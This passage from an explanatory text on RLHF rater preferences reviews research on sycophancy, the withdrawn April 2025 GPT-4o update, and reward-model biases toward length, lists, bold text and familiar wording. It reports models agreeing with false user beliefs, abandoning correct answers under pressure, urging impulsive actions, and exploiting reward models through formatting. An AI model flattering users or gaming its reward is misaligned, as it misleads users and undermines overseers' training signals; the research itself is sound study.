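Another option is to train a separate model for each group, as Ali and colleagues did in their experiment. This gives a minority its own model, but people in the same group also disagree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44. Narrower groups might agree more, but dividing the 123 DICES raters by three age groups, four ethnic groups and two genders would leave about five people in each group.

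Jury learning avoids fixed groups by training a model to predict how individual raters would judge an item. The developer then chooses a jury and counts its predicted votes. In the 70:30 example, suppose 90% of raters belong to group A, of whom 75% accept the item, and 10% belong to group B, of whom 25% accept it. A jury drawn in proportion gives 70% acceptance, while one with equal numbers from each group gives 50%. If the item is a joke about group B, an equal jury may well be fairer, but the developer has to defend that choice with reasons beyond the rating data.

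Survey researchers usually correct an unbalanced sample by giving underrepresented people more weight. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, propose a similar correction for raters. If a dataset should have six ratings from each of two groups but has only three from one of them, the developer counts each of those three twice. This restores the balance without collecting more ratings, but it adds no new opinions, and any mistake in those three ratings also counts twice.

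### Disagreements not worth keeping

The main objection to all these remedies is that some raters are wrong. If 30% of raters reject an image of a band neutrophil because they don't know that its nucleus should be horseshoe-shaped, storing their votes preserves a mistake. Giving them their own model or seats on a jury would be worse. A majority can also be wrong about facts, so the image should be checked against reliable evidence or by someone with the right training.

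Other disagreements arise because raters interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. These raters may share the same values and would perhaps agree if the instructions specified the meaning. Some recorded preferences may not be real opinions, since the same person can answer differently the next time. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want developers to check what the ratings measure before deciding how to combine them.

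In practice, the kinds of disagreement are often mixed together. In DICES, a safety expert's label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of conversations, mostly because the expert called a conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The experts may have recognized dangers that ordinary people missed, or they may have applied a company policy that many users would find too strict. The overall label can't show which, because it combines questions of fact, such as whether a conversation contains misinformation, with more contested ones, such as whether it is unfairly biased. But DICES also stores the answers to each question separately, so a developer could check the misinformation answers against evidence and keep the full spread of opinion on bias.

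## Raters who favour agreement, and models that flatter

Raters who disagree about religion or toxicity may still all prefer answers that agree with the user. Training on that preference can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it affirms a user's stated beliefs at the expense of accuracy. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a sycophantic chatbot agrees. Agreeing with a user who says Canberra isn't sycophancy, because the user is right.

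In RLHF, people judge answers generated by a chatbot, and these answers are synthetic training examples. Raters who favour agreement therefore help decide which of its own answers the model learns from.

### What human preferences reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed evidence that human preferences contribute to sycophancy. They tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Llama 2 fell by up to 27%.

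To see what raters had rewarded, they took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH, Anthropic's preference dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. Sharma and colleagues then fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the sum. Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal, and each α measures how much that feature counts. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

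No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favored truthful answers, other things being equal.

This analysis doesn't separate agreeing with users who are right from agreeing with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by having an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied the grader to HH, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers.

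| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Difference (more − less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. HH fits this conclusion, since the preference was 14.5 points when the claim was factual and valid but only 3.4 when it was an invalid claim about morality or relationships. Chatbot Arena fits less well, because the preference was 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid claims about morality or relationships. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to those invalid claims. The datasets differ in their raters, instructions and prompts, so it is hard to say which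 of these matters most.

Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether people choose a sycophantic answer over a correct one. They collected 266 common misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2, trained on both human and AI judgments, scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time, possibly in part because the sycophantic answer was fuller. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic one higher 45% of the time.

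Crowd-workers usually preferred the explained corrections too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had no internet access and were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs. The experiment therefore measured whether raters could recognize a persuasive falsehood, not whether people like being told they are right. The sycophantic answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

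Optimizing for the reward had mixed effects. When Claude 2's reward model was used to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to whether a user liked a text.

In a harder test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception. Claude 2's reward model still picked a sycophantic answer for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect selector would have done so for about 25%, presumably because none of the answers to those misconceptions were truthful.

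### From a reward gap to more agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization increases sycophancy and when it reduces it. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. With b for the inverse penalty, 1/β, RLHF's ideal result weights each original answer by exp(b·r), so the agreement rate after training is

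E₀[A · exp(b·r)] / E₀[exp(b·r)]

where E₀ is an average over the original model's answers. Subtracting the original agreement rate, E₀[A], gives

change = Cov₀(A, exp(b·r)) / E₀[exp(b·r)]

Cov₀ is the covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to get larger weights than correcting ones.

If b is small, exp(b·r) is close to 1 + b·r and the denominator is close to 1. The first change in the agreement rate is then b times the covariance between agreement and reward. Because A can only be 0 or 1, this covariance reduces to a gap in average reward:

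change ≈ b · a · (1 − a) · (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers)

Here, *a* is the original agreement rate. Light optimization therefore increases sycophancy if agreeing answers score higher on average, and reduces it if they score lower.

Suppose that the model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time and that agreeing answers score 0.2 higher, which corresponds to a 55:45 preference among raters. With b = 1, the approximation gives a rise of 1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 4.2 percentage points. The exact figure is 4.4. With b = 10, the approximation is no longer reliable, but the exact formula is simple if reward is otherwise equal. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(10 × 0.2), or about 7.4, and the new rate is

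(0.3 × 7.4) / (0.3 × 7.4 + 0.7) ≈ 76%

The result depends heavily on the starting rate. If the model had started out agreeing 1% of the time, the same training would have raised the rate to only 7%.

When rewards vary within each group, strong optimization depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.2, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are excellent and score 1. Agreeing answers have the higher average, so with b = 1 agreement rises from 30% to about 33%. With b = 10, the excellent corrections dominate and agreement falls to 0.3%. Effects like this could partly explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, though nobody has tested that explanation on their data.

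The reward gap in turn comes from the raters' choices. If the Bradley-Terry model describes those choices exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. The reward can therefore favour correction even when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, because the agreeing answer there is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

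Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. An agreeing answer may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief and think the answer is correct. They conjecture that if the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. Chatbot Arena users do judge answers to their own prompts, and the figures from that site are consistent with the conjecture, but they don't isolate the cause.

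### How often the reward favors agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap using factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers from a model told to support the user and 64 from a model told to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

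The gap also predicted the effect of optimization. As N increased, choosing the best of N answers from a separate model produced more sycophancy where the gap favored agreement and less where it favored correction. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it.

The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of these effects. The two sets of instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and the reward models may have responded to the style. Some prompts also contained no mistake to correct. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one example asks for the chatbot's favorite color.

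Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement:

λ = max(0, (1/b) · ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(b·r) over agreeing and correcting answers. In the example where agreement rose to 76%, λ is exactly 0.2, and the penalty keeps agreement at 30%. They proved that, among models that agree no more often than the original, this penalty gives the one closest to ordinary RLHF.

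The penalty leaves the original 30% in place. It also requires the developer to know when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees with the user. A model could learn to exploit the agreement detector's mistakes, for example by implying agreement in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, where a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

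### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Part of the reward therefore came from ordinary users judging replies to their own messages, not only from paid raters.

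OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores agreeing answers 0.3 lower than corrections, and user feedback scores them 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.14 and training discourages agreement. At equal weights the gap is +0.10 and training encourages agreement, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

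Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it. OpenAI launched the model because of those users' response, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

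The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was poorly suited to catching a fault that came partly from rewarding thumbs-up ratings. The final plausibility rating in the bone marrow experiment had the same weakness.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had recognized the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

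A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer one, OpenAI promises to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so we don't know how much of the change came from user feedback.

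### Sycophancy before RLHF

Raters can't be the only cause of sycophancy, since Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for sycophancy at three stages of training. They tested each one as a base model, which has learned only to continue text, then after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and after training on preferences.

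| Behavior | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
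| Validates or avoids challenging the user | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's largest later increase was 11.7 points on agreement with opinions, and it came from a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

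These results weaken the case against preference training more than they weaken the case against human raters. Other models, already preference-trained, wrote many of the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, so raters' preference for agreement could have reached the new models through those examples.

The preference stage often involved no human raters either. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, explain that almost half of OLMo 3's preference pairs simply treat a large model's answer as better than a small model's. GPT-4.1 judged nearly all the rest. Tülu 3 also used an AI judge.

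Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect of preference training on OLMo 3. They had a user object after the model answered multiple-choice questions correctly. After preference training, the share of correct answers it abandoned rose from 12% to 32%. On Tülu 3 the share fell slightly, as it did in Yang and colleagues' test.

The OLMo 3 preference data contained no obvious sycophancy, so a rater who checked each pair for flattery would have found nothing to remove. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the model was right to comply. But the large model that wrote many of the preferred answers was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one that wrote the rejected answers. When Blank and colleagues trained a new model on just these pairs, it abandoned 35% of its answers, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected labels.

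The instructions given to AI judges can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges told to reward values the researchers thought likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The trained models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the judges rewarded the opposite values.

Studies disagree about when sycophancy begins partly because they measure different behaviors. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model already shifted toward an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that OLMo 2 began responding to suggested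 answers within its first few billion tokens of training.

The results differed when a user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. Base models largely kept their answers, and every later version gave in more often. Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. Suppose a base model favors the right answer by 1 unit of log-odds, a fine-tuned model favors it by 3, and a user's claim shifts both by 2. Only the base model changes its answer, although the claim influenced both equally.

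### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Models differ widely in how often they agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and older ones such as GPT-4o, with 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Because the messages were meant to be provocative, these figures don't estimate how often the models flatter people in ordinary use.

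The models averaged 34.2% when users seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A developer who tests a chatbot without such profiles could therefore underestimate how sycophantic it will be once it remembers its users.

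## Raters' liking for length, formatting and familiar wording

Raters' preferences about style can affect every answer, while their preference for agreement matters only when a user has said something to agree with. Style preferences are often slight, but they still matter because a model can add a bulleted list much more easily than it can improve the content, and either change may raise the reward.

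### Lists and bold text

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared how often seven features appeared in preferred and rejected chatbot answers. The table shows the counts for human votes on Chatbot Arena and for GPT-4's judgments on AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark.

| Feature | People: preferred / rejected | GPT-4: preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 |
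| Lists | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% |
| Bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% / 15.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% / 6.5% | 10.1% / 9.1% |
| Links | 1.2% / 1.1% | 1.6% / 1.3% |
| Emojis | 0.7% / 0.6% | 2.0% / 1.4% |

These counts don't show that people chose an answer because of its formatting. If the better chatbots also used more lists, answers with lists would win more often even if voters ignored the lists. To isolate the effect of formatting, Zhang and colleagues made 200 pairs of answers for each feature, identical except that one version had the feature removed. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time. But they tested these pairs only on AI judges and reward models, not on people.

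They then measured how little data it takes to bias a reward model toward a format, such as lists or bold text. They started with comparisons that GPT-4 had judged and deleted every answer containing the format. Then they added at most a few hundred pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected one didn't. Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs were 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they were 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

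This result is less surprising because the researchers had deleted all the other lists, which left the added pairs as the only evidence about lists in the reward model's training data. Those pairs were also all consistent with each other. In ordinary feedback data, many other pairs would contain lists, and raters would reject some of the answers that used them. Still, a few hundred consistent choices between otherwise equal answers can evidently teach a reward model a rule about formatting.

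Later training exploited that rule. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote five answers to each prompt, and Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train it to prefer the answer that the reward model ranked highest over the one ranked lowest. The model already used lists and bold text often, and it used both more after training, even with the reward model whose training data had contained neither.

The effect was stronger with online training, in which the model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score. After 20,000 prompts, online training produced about as much formatting as training on a single batch of answers to 60,000 prompts. Each round starts with a model that already formats more heavily, so its next answers contain even more formatting to reward.

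Deleting the formatted answers removed 57% of the comparisons and made the reward model less accurate. Training the reward model to give separate scores for quality and format worked better. The training included a penalty if the quality score rose with the number of bold words or list items. When the researchers used only the quality score, the preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy.

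### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied RLHF on three datasets, including WebGPT, which contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. On WebGPT, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. To separate out the effect of length, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. The average rise was 0.02, out of a total rise of 0.82, so only about 2% of the gain came from anything besides length. That share was 53% on the dataset labeled from website upvotes and 27% on the one labeled by an automatic procedure.

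Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. Length alone doesn't explain this preference. The length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of 48%. The researchers suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged repetitive padding and led to more descriptive answers.

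The WebGPT reward model relied heavily on length. When the researchers balanced the comparisons so that longer answers had no overall advantage, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Length controls have improved a lot since then. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales rewards to discourage needless length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8.

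Correcting the reward models themselves has been harder. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and reward in a standard reward model, and the best correction tested reduced this only to 0.468. The correlation shouldn't necessarily be zero, since some longer answers are better.

Corrections for length bias can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models preferred correct answers to school math problems over wrong ones. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). A reward model that ignored padding would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model chose it more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the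 preference for long answers, chose it less often when it was padded.

A length penalty may also shift the problem to another trait. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for each extra token. Its answers got shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed about the same as before training. Reward models often favor confident wording. All five that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an admission of uncertainty. Once the penalty reduced the reward for longer answers, expressing confidence was another way to raise it. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases and found that none included enough evidence to show it had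 removed a bias without creating or strengthening another.

### Did raters teach models to "delve"?

Chatbots also overuse particular words. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that had suddenly become common in scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. The words were much less common in news, Wikipedia and older abstracts, so ordinary training text was an unlikely cause. Human feedback was a plausible cause, but their first experiment on it was inconclusive.

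Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again. They asked two versions of a small Llama model to continue 9,853 medical abstracts. One was the base model, and the other had been through instruction and preference training. The trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model. (In about two million words, 0.6 per million means only one or two uses, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.)

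Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer text containing the words that the trained Llama used more. The trained Llama wrote hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts. They scored each version by how many of these words it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had increased more. They chose 30 abstracts with a large gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring versions, and paired those versions. The two sets averaged 105 and 104 words per text.

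The study recruited 400 raters from countries in the Global South, because AI companies often hire there. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each was asked to judge 20 pairs. Nearly half of the raters were excluded, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings.

The participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a score difference of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.10. RLHF with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of that version by about 2.6, so a model that had produced the two versions equally often would produce that one about 72% of the time. A preference too small to notice in any one comparison could make a model use these words noticeably more often.

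The 2.4-point lead could easily be due to chance, however. The main statistical test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between texts, but it tests whether the share differs from zero rather than from 50%, the relevant comparison. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the lead is only about 1.5 standard errors.

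The experiment also didn't test "delve". Juzek and Ward removed every text containing one of the 21 notorious words because readers had begun to react against them. They kept "nuanced", which had the largest increase of any word in the trained Llama, but participants chose the versions containing it only 46.6% of the time. In the other pairs, they chose the higher-scoring version 54.5% of the time. Perhaps participants had come to associate "nuanced" with AI. The paired texts may also have differed in sentence structure. The researchers didn't train a model on the ratings to see whether its vocabulary changed.

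One popular but unconfirmed hypothesis is that raters in countries such as Nigeria favor "delve" because it is more common in their English. Juzek and Ward (2024) searched samples of several national varieties of English and did not find the 21 words especially common in any of them. Most samples had only about a million words, so the search could have missed a difference in how often a rare word is used. The 2025 experiment can't settle the question because it had no comparison group from other regions.

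Juzek and Ward suggest two other explanations. One is that raters tend to be young and may favor words that are already spreading, as most of the overused words were before chatbots arrived. The other is that people skimming an unfamiliar abstract may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Researchers could compare these explanations by showing the same pairs to people of different ages and nationalities, with and without time pressure.

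Some verbal habits have other causes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a reward signal that favored words for creatures. OpenAI later found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, so a habit can return through training data.

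### Why familiar answers win

A preference for certain words could be part of a broader preference for familiar text, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call typicality bias. They draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have encountered before and to judge easily processed text as more truthful. They measure an answer's familiarity by p(y), the probability that a base model gives to answer y, and assume that raters' judgments produce the reward

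r(y) = q(y) + α · log p(y)

Here q(y) is the answer's true quality and α is the strength of the bias. If RLHF starts from the same base model, its usual factor of exp(r/β) makes the new probability proportional to

p(y) · exp(q(y)/β) · exp((α/β) · log p(y)) = p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

When answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and cancels out. Training then raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

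Suppose two equally good answers start at 60% and 40%, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The power is 6. Since 0.6⁶ is about 0.0467 and 0.4⁶ is about 0.0041, the new shares are about 92% and 8%. The difference in reward is only 0.5 × ln(60/40), or about 0.20, so the raters' preference is small, and they choose the more familiar answer about 55% of the time. The shift happens in a single round of training, before repeated retraining causes any loss of variety.

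To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the answer that was more probable under a base model. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

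These estimates can't go straight into the formula, even though they look close to the 0.5 in the example. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the average log-probability per token. For two answers of 100 tokens, a difference of 0.1 per token is a difference of 10 for the whole answer, so an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an α of only 0.0057 in the formula. With β = 0.1, the power would be about 1.06, and a 60:40 split would barely change. The data support the direction of the bias much better than the strong sharpening in the example.

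Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Clear, well-organized writing may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case raters would be right to prefer it.

The proposed remedy changes the prompt and needs no further training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than for one joke. The most likely response is then a varied set instead of a stock joke. In creative writing, this increased diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times.

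The researchers also tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, scoring diversity by how much its answers differed in meaning. The base model scored 22.5%. After preference training, the model scored 5.3% with an ordinary prompt and about 15% with the new prompt, which brought diversity back to about two-thirds of the base model's level.

Much of the gain in diversity comes from asking for several answers at once. Across the models tested on poems, diversity averaged 11.4% with ordinary prompts, 18.3% when the prompt asked for five poems, and 21.9% when it also asked for probabilities.

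The extra variety also made synthetic data more useful. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 math problems with each kind of prompt, another model solved them, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the results. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.2% on three math tests. Training on problems from ordinary prompts lowered its average to 26.1%, while problems from the list prompt raised it to 30.5% and those from the probability prompt raised it to 32.7%.

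The remedy's success shows that much of the variety remains after training, but not that raters caused the loss. Tülu's answers had already become less varied during supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the stage with the largest drop differs between model families, and finds that some models produce more variety than the data they are meant to match.

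### A real preference or a shortcut?

Readers may want some of these features. Headings help people find one step in a long set of instructions, and familiar words are usually easier to understand. A developer who removes every preference for such features could make the answers worse.

Lamparth and colleagues explain that many different reward functions can fit the same choices, so comparisons alone may not distinguish a feature that matters to raters from one that doesn't. Raters can reward a trait they never noticed if better answers tend to have it.

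Researchers could test what influences raters by changing one feature of a response and keeping the content the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes instructions for this kind of rewriting, such as replacing jargon with everyday language. If raters consistently chose a version with headings over the same text without them, the headings would be influencing their choice. To find out whether headings also help readers, researchers could ask people to find a fact or follow instructions in each version, and measure their speed and mistakes.

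Another test is to put the attractive format on a wrong answer. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time when both are plain, but only 60% of the time when the wrong one has headings. Unless they care more about headings than accuracy, they are using the formatting as a shortcut that interferes with their judgment. If the figure stays at 80%, and they also prefer headings when both answers are correct, the preference for headings is more likely to be real. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical, which suggests that style can outweigh accuracy.

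These tests should cover different tasks and amounts of formatting. A reader may want a list in a recipe but not in a condolence letter, and may find one bold phrase helpful and twenty distracting. A reward model that has learned only to score more bold text higher would miss both distinctions.

Even a real preference shouldn't be amplified without limit. If 55% of readers want headings and 45% don't, a model that uses them 88% of the time serves the second group badly. Researchers could test whether people's choices are stable by showing the same people similar pairs on another day. If the choices are stable, a formatting setting would suit both groups better than a single default.

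## An audit of seven feedback datasets

Researchers can test whether a feature of an answer affects votes by changing that feature and asking for new votes, but only if they already suspect it. Developers also hold large collections of past votes, usually without the raters' reasons. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to search such collections for features that predict raters' choices, without listing the features in advance.

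The audit covered seven datasets: LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), HH, PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF, the AI-judged preference data for Tülu 3, and a set of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. People wrote the Reddit comments, so that dataset isn't synthetic.

### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues break each stored comparison into a prompt p, two candidate answers A and B, and a label y that records the rater's choice. The probability of a particular record is

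P(p, A, B, y) = P(p) · P(A, B | p) · P(y | p, A, B)

The rater's judgment enters only through the last factor. The first two determine what the rater has to judge.

A measurable preference is a feature on which the candidate answers differ, so votes could show whether raters favor or disfavor it. An expressed preference is a feature that actually predicts the votes. For example, suppose d is 1 if only answer A takes a religious view, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. In a Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing A is σ(β · d), where σ is the logistic function and β is how strongly raters favor religious answers. If d is 0 in every pair, this chance is 50% whatever β is, so β can't be estimated from any number of votes.

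PRISM and Community Alignment both told raters to start conversations about values, but the models' answers vary in different ways. In PRISM, the answers come from many models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote the answers to reflect diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they discuss tradition or social justice. A developer can audit how the answers differ before paying for any votes, and generate new answers if an important difference is missing.

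### From two answers to a list of features

Suppose a user asks how to read an ex-partner's email. Answer A is a 20-word refusal, answer B is 120 words of instructions, and the rater picks B.

An embedding model first turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. In a simplified example with three numbers, answer A might be (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) and answer B (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). Subtracting B from A gives (0.6, −0.4, 0). The third number might represent the topic of email, which cancels out because both answers share it.

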